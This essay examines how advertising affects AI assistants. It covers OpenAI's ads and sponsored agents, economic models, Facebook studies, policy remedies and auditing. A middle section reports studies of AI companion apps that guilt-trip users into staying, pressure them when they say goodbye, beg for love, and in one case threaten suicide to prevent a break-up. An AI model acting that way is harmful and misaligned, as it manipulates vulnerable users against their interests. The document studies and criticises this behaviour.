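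Google, a more encouraging precedent, has kept its search ads labelled and separate from its unpaid results for more than 25 years, although it dropped the coloured background that made the ads easy to spot. A barrier can therefore last for decades even as the ads become more prominent.

OpenAI's own position on ads has already changed once. Sam Altman had called them a "last resort" about two years before they arrived, according to Tangermann, in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. Since then the company has kept repeating its promise of answer independence while expanding what surrounds the answers:

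| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| 16 January | A plan for ads below answers, based on the current conversation; users can turn off personalisation |
| 9 February | Ad selection that also uses past chats and earlier responses to ads |
| 31 August | Plans for businesses to interact with users in "more native ways" |
| 16 September | A test of Sponsored Agents |

The last of these matters most. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that a person who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The promise of independence covers ChatGPT's answers but not this agent's, so OpenAI could keep its promise while users talk to a persuasive seller. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, had warned that ads might move out of their separate box, citing an OpenAI executive's suggestion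 that users might soon ask an ad questions.

People who click on an ad presumably realise they are dealing with a business, so a sponsored agent is more honest than hidden promotion. But labels and a warning did little to protect people from Salvi and colleagues' bookseller. The harm sponsored agents do will depend on what OpenAI lets sponsors tell them to do and whether the agents can use what ChatGPT remembers.

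OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent has also become less prominent. It was among the principles the company published in January, but it does not appear in the February or August announcements. The omission doesn't mean OpenAI has withdrawn the promise, and the February announcement refers back to the January principles. Still, the omission deserves attention because the promise addresses incentives that a technical barrier leaves in place.

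### When only some people pay to avoid ads

ChatGPT's more expensive plans have no ads, but an economic model suggests that offering such plans can lead a company to treat its other users worse.

Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, imagine a platform that offers entertainment and shows ads for one firm's product. The platform can charge users, the firm, or both. The product suits some people and not others, and the ads give people real information about whether it suits them. Sophisticated users interpret the ads correctly. Naive users underestimate how often an ad will appeal to someone the product doesn't suit, perhaps because they don't realise how closely the ad is tailored to them.

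In one of the paper's examples, the product suits half of all users. The ad appeals to 70% of the people it suits and 30% of the people it doesn't. Naive users believe that it can appeal only to people it suits. After seeing the ad, users estimate the chance that the product suits them as follows:

| | If the ad appeals | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated users | 70% | 30% | 50% |
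| Naive users | 100% | 23% | 62% |

In the model, sophisticated users become better shoppers, but their average estimate stays at 50%. They therefore buy no more in total, and the firm gains nothing by advertising to them. Naive users buy more than they should, so the firm pays the platform to reach them.

If naive users misjudge ads badly enough, the platform earns more from ads than from subscriptions. It then shows naive users as many ads as they will tolerate. The advertiser raises its price because demand has grown, and the higher price also hurts sophisticated users. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist.

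A platform that can offer only one plan has a reason to limit ads, because too many would drive sophisticated users away. If it can also sell an ad-free plan, it can keep earning money from those users while showing naive users many ads. Ads therefore become profitable even when they mislead people less. Subscribers avoid the ads but still pay the higher price for the product.

In the model, competition doesn't reliably solve the problem. Two firms selling identical products would normally undercut each other until neither made a profit, but ads leave people with different impressions of the products, so both firms can charge more. If a platform can choose how misleading its ads are, it chooses the most misleading kind available. The harm is smaller when naive users learn from disappointing purchases, but it doesn't disappear.

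The model probably describes ChatGPT only in part. Acemoglu and colleagues say it is less suited to search services where people mainly want an answer to a query and have no choice of plan. ChatGPT offers a choice of plans, but many of its users come with a specific query. The model also assumes that everyone can afford the subscription and that the platform sets the fee so high that subscribers gain nothing overall from the service, whereas real subscribers often get much more value than they pay for.

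Even so, ad-free plans have a drawback in the model. The people most bothered by ads are the most likely to pay to avoid them. Once they do, the company hears fewer complaints from its remaining users when it shows more ads.

### What users gain when the ads disappear

If ads seriously harmed users, we might expect people who never saw them to value a service more. Facebook has kept ads out of the newsfeeds of a random 0.5% of its users since 2013. In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries, some of whom saw ads and some of whom didn't (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025). They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $5 and $100, and later made a real offer to a few of those who said yes.

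The median user without ads wanted $31.95 to leave Facebook for a month, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18, or about 10%, so any real effect on the median is probably smaller. Users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so removing ads from an otherwise unchanged service can increase use.

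Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research. But a study by university researchers without Meta funding also found that people tolerate ads well. In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave American Facebook users a browser extension. For one group, it hid 82% of ads. This increased their time on Facebook by only 6% and did not change how much money they wanted in exchange for leaving Facebook. For another group, the extension replaced targeted ads with ads meant for other people. These users clicked on fewer ads and, in the long run, spent 13% less time on Facebook, which suggests that they found targeted ads more relevant.

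The researchers then used their results to simulate other business models. Ad funding left users better off than subscriptions did, because people were much more sensitive to a fee than to ads. When the simulated platform offered both options, about 17% of users chose to pay.

These studies are good evidence that seeing ads does the typical Facebook user little harm. They don't test whether relying on ad revenue leads a company to build a worse product. People who saw no ads still got their rankings and notifications from a company that earned nearly all its money from advertising. The simulations likewise held content quality constant across business models. And people who overpaid for something because of an ad wouldn't have reported the loss unless they noticed it.

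Acemoglu and colleagues accept that ads cause little direct annoyance, and suggest that most of the harm comes from effects on the wider market, such as higher prices. The evidence on prices does not clearly support this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which American product prices rose after digital ads became less effective. Nils Wernerfelt, a member of Brynjolfsson's team, argues in Pavlus's *Everyone hates ads on social media* that some of the zeal for regulating online ads may therefore be misplaced.

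The Facebook results may also understate how much ads can affect users of an assistant, because people often use assistants to decide what to buy. To test this, researchers would have to measure what people bought and how much they paid, as well as how much they valued the service.

### Can a company without ads still exploit its users?

Anthropic explains its decision to keep Claude free of ads with the example of a user who sleeps badly. An assistant without ads would look for causes such as stress or habits, while an ad-funded one would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic also argues that people reveal more to an assistant than to a search engine, and that companies don't yet understand how a model's goals affect its behaviour well enough to add a commercial goal safely. It accepts that opt-in ads might avoid some of these problems, but expects advertising incentives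 to grow once a company builds its revenue targets around ads.

Anthropic sells subscriptions and business contracts in competition with OpenAI, so this position also helps its marketing. A company with no ad income has less reason to steer that sleepless user towards a mattress, but it still has reasons to keep people coming back.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test of how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and checked them for manipulation, such as guilt-tripping, pressure to answer or hints that the user would miss something.

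| App | Carried ads? | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The two apps that manipulated users most often carried ads. Replika and Character.ai had no ads, yet they manipulated users more often than Chai did. Six apps are too few to isolate the effect of advertising, but they show that an app without ads can still be manipulative. Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and is legally a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can function without such tactics.

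Manipulative goodbyes prolonged conversations in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. When the companion said it wanted "to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages, out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. More forceful tactics, such as pretending to grab the user's arm, also kept people talking, partly by making them angry enough to reply. In a later experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to abandon the app, so a company that judged these tactics only by conversation length would overlook the risk of losing users.

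Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, found similar behaviour in longer relationships. They interviewed 16 young adults who had been romantically involved with AI companions, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. Companions begged for love and claimed to need care, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The study is too small to show how common such behaviour is. Neither study establishes whether the companies designed this behaviour or the models learned it from romantic fiction and role play.

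Streaming services have also pursued engagement without ads. In 2017, when Netflix earned its money from subscriptions, its chief executive Reed Hastings described sleep as a competitor. Netflix added a plan with ads five years later. By 2025, among streaming services that offered plans both with and without ads, 46% of subscriptions carried ads, according to figures that Acemoglu and colleagues cite. Platform Papers' *Advertising is an emergent property* argues that successful platforms often reject ads at first and adopt them once they are large, because attention on a crowded platform becomes valuable. Anthropic has also left itself the option of adopting ads later, promising only to explain its reasons if it ever has to reconsider.

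A flat subscription fee gives a company less reason to maximize use, because extra messages add to its costs but not its revenue. Its ideal customer renews every month and uses the service moderately. That is better for users than a business that earns more with every message, as long as they renew because the assistant is useful. But a company can also win renewals by making people emotionally attached to the assistant, or by making their stored memories hard to move to another service. Removing ads therefore largely removes the conflict of interest over what an assistant recommends, but the company can still profit from users' dependence on it.

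### A tax, a ban or a break-up

Governments could use a tax to move companies away from advertising. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a flat tax on ad revenue improves welfare if the platform would otherwise offer a plan with ads and the tax is high enough to change its business model. Suppose, for example, that a company can earn $3 per user from ads or $2 from subscriptions. A 20% tax leaves $2.40 from ads, so the company keeps the ads and users gain nothing. A 40% tax leaves $1.80, so the company switches to subscriptions.

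A more precise policy would tax only ads above a certain level, because some ads give people useful information. In the model, the government would combine this tax with subsidies that lower the product's price and remove the subscription fee. This policy would need much more information than governments usually have, and Acemoglu and colleagues don't calculate a rate for either tax.

Lina Khan made the legal case for a stronger remedy, separating the businesses, in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). American law has at various times stopped railways from transporting goods they produced and kept banks out of other lines of business. Khan proposed similar limits for dominant technology platforms that compete with the businesses that depend on them. Separation removes the motive for abuse, and it is easier to enforce than a ban on particular abuses because regulators don't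 have to detect each one.

Her argument fits an assistant that recommends its owner's products better than one that shows other companies' ads. Splitting off the ad business might not help users much. If OpenAI had to sell its ad unit, the buyer could pay OpenAI for every click in ChatGPT, just as advertising networks pay independent websites. OpenAI would then have the same incentive to keep people talking and shopping. A break-up would help only if the law also limited how the two companies paid each other and what personal data they shared.

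A ban on ads would remove that income altogether, but lawmakers would have to define an ad. A company whose assistant books hotels could charge the hotels a commission instead, and would then have a reason to recommend those that paid most. A ban that also covered commissions and paid placement would address the conflict over recommendations most fully, but it would reduce free access the most.

### Who would lose free access?

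OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they let people who can't or won't pay use better AI. It says ads help fund the computing behind its Free plan and its Go plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States. That comes to $96 a year, a serious expense for a poor household. Hitzig agrees that leaving the best AI to those who can pay would be harmful, and notes that top subscriptions cost $200 or more a month.

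So far, though, ads pay for only a small part of this access. Even at the $3 billion annual rate reported after Cyber Monday, they bring in about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT was free for more than three years before it had ads, and investors and paying customers covered the cost. Investors won't cover losses forever, so the argument may become stronger as the company faces pressure to make a profit.

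If ads disappeared, OpenAI would probably tighten message limits or offer weaker free models rather than close the Free plan. People with little money who use ChatGPT heavily would lose the most. Many of them live in poorer countries, where ads bring in less. In early 2022, Facebook earned about $16 a month per user in the United States and Canada, compared with a worldwide average of $3.18 a month. Ads therefore support free access in poor countries mainly if the company funds it with revenue from users in rich countries.

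Hitzig's essay rejects the choice between exclusion and manipulation, and offers three alternatives:

- **Cross-subsidy.** Businesses that use AI for work people once did would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else, much as American telephone companies contribute to a fund for rural and low-income customers.
- **Binding oversight.** The company would keep its ads, but a board of independent experts and users' representatives would decide which conversation data they could use.
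- **Independent control of data.** A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users would hold their data. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, already lets its members decide case by case whether researchers can use their health records.

A cross-subsidy looks affordable at present. OpenAI projected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so a surcharge of roughly 9% on its non-ad revenue would replace $3 billion of ad income if no customers left. The subsidy would be much harder to fund if ads grew to a third of revenue. A company that imposed the surcharge alone might also lose business to cheaper rivals, so a government would probably have to require it of every company.

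The other two proposals would do more to protect what an assistant remembers about users than to keep advertising from influencing its conversations. Hitzig's board would have authority over data, policy changes and what the company tells users. It would also need a say in how the company trains its model and chooses new versions, because an assistant can encourage longer or more commercial conversations without using any personal data for ads.

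### How to tell whether a barrier is eroding

Comparing the answers given to users with and without ads could reveal favouritism towards advertisers, but not changes that affect everyone, including paying customers who use the same model. Facebook's long experiment has the same limitation, because its users without ads were still affected by the company's other decisions.

Auditors could look for those wider changes by repeating the same tests every few months on several assistants, with and without ads. They could count how often each assistant ends a finished task with an invitation to continue, suggests a purchase the user didn't ask about, or saves a note about something the user might buy. They could easily add De Freitas and colleagues' goodbye test. If an assistant gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, its true rate in that test would probably be below 1.5%. Advertising would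 be a likely cause if such behaviour increased only in the ad-funded assistants, but competition for users would be a better explanation if it increased in all of them.

Some of the best evidence is inside the companies. An auditor could check whether the teams that design an assistant see ad revenue in their test results, whether their bonuses depend on it, and what share of the company's income comes from ads. The most convincing sign that the separation still held would be a record of the company rejecting changes for making the assistant less useful, even though they had raised ad income in tests.
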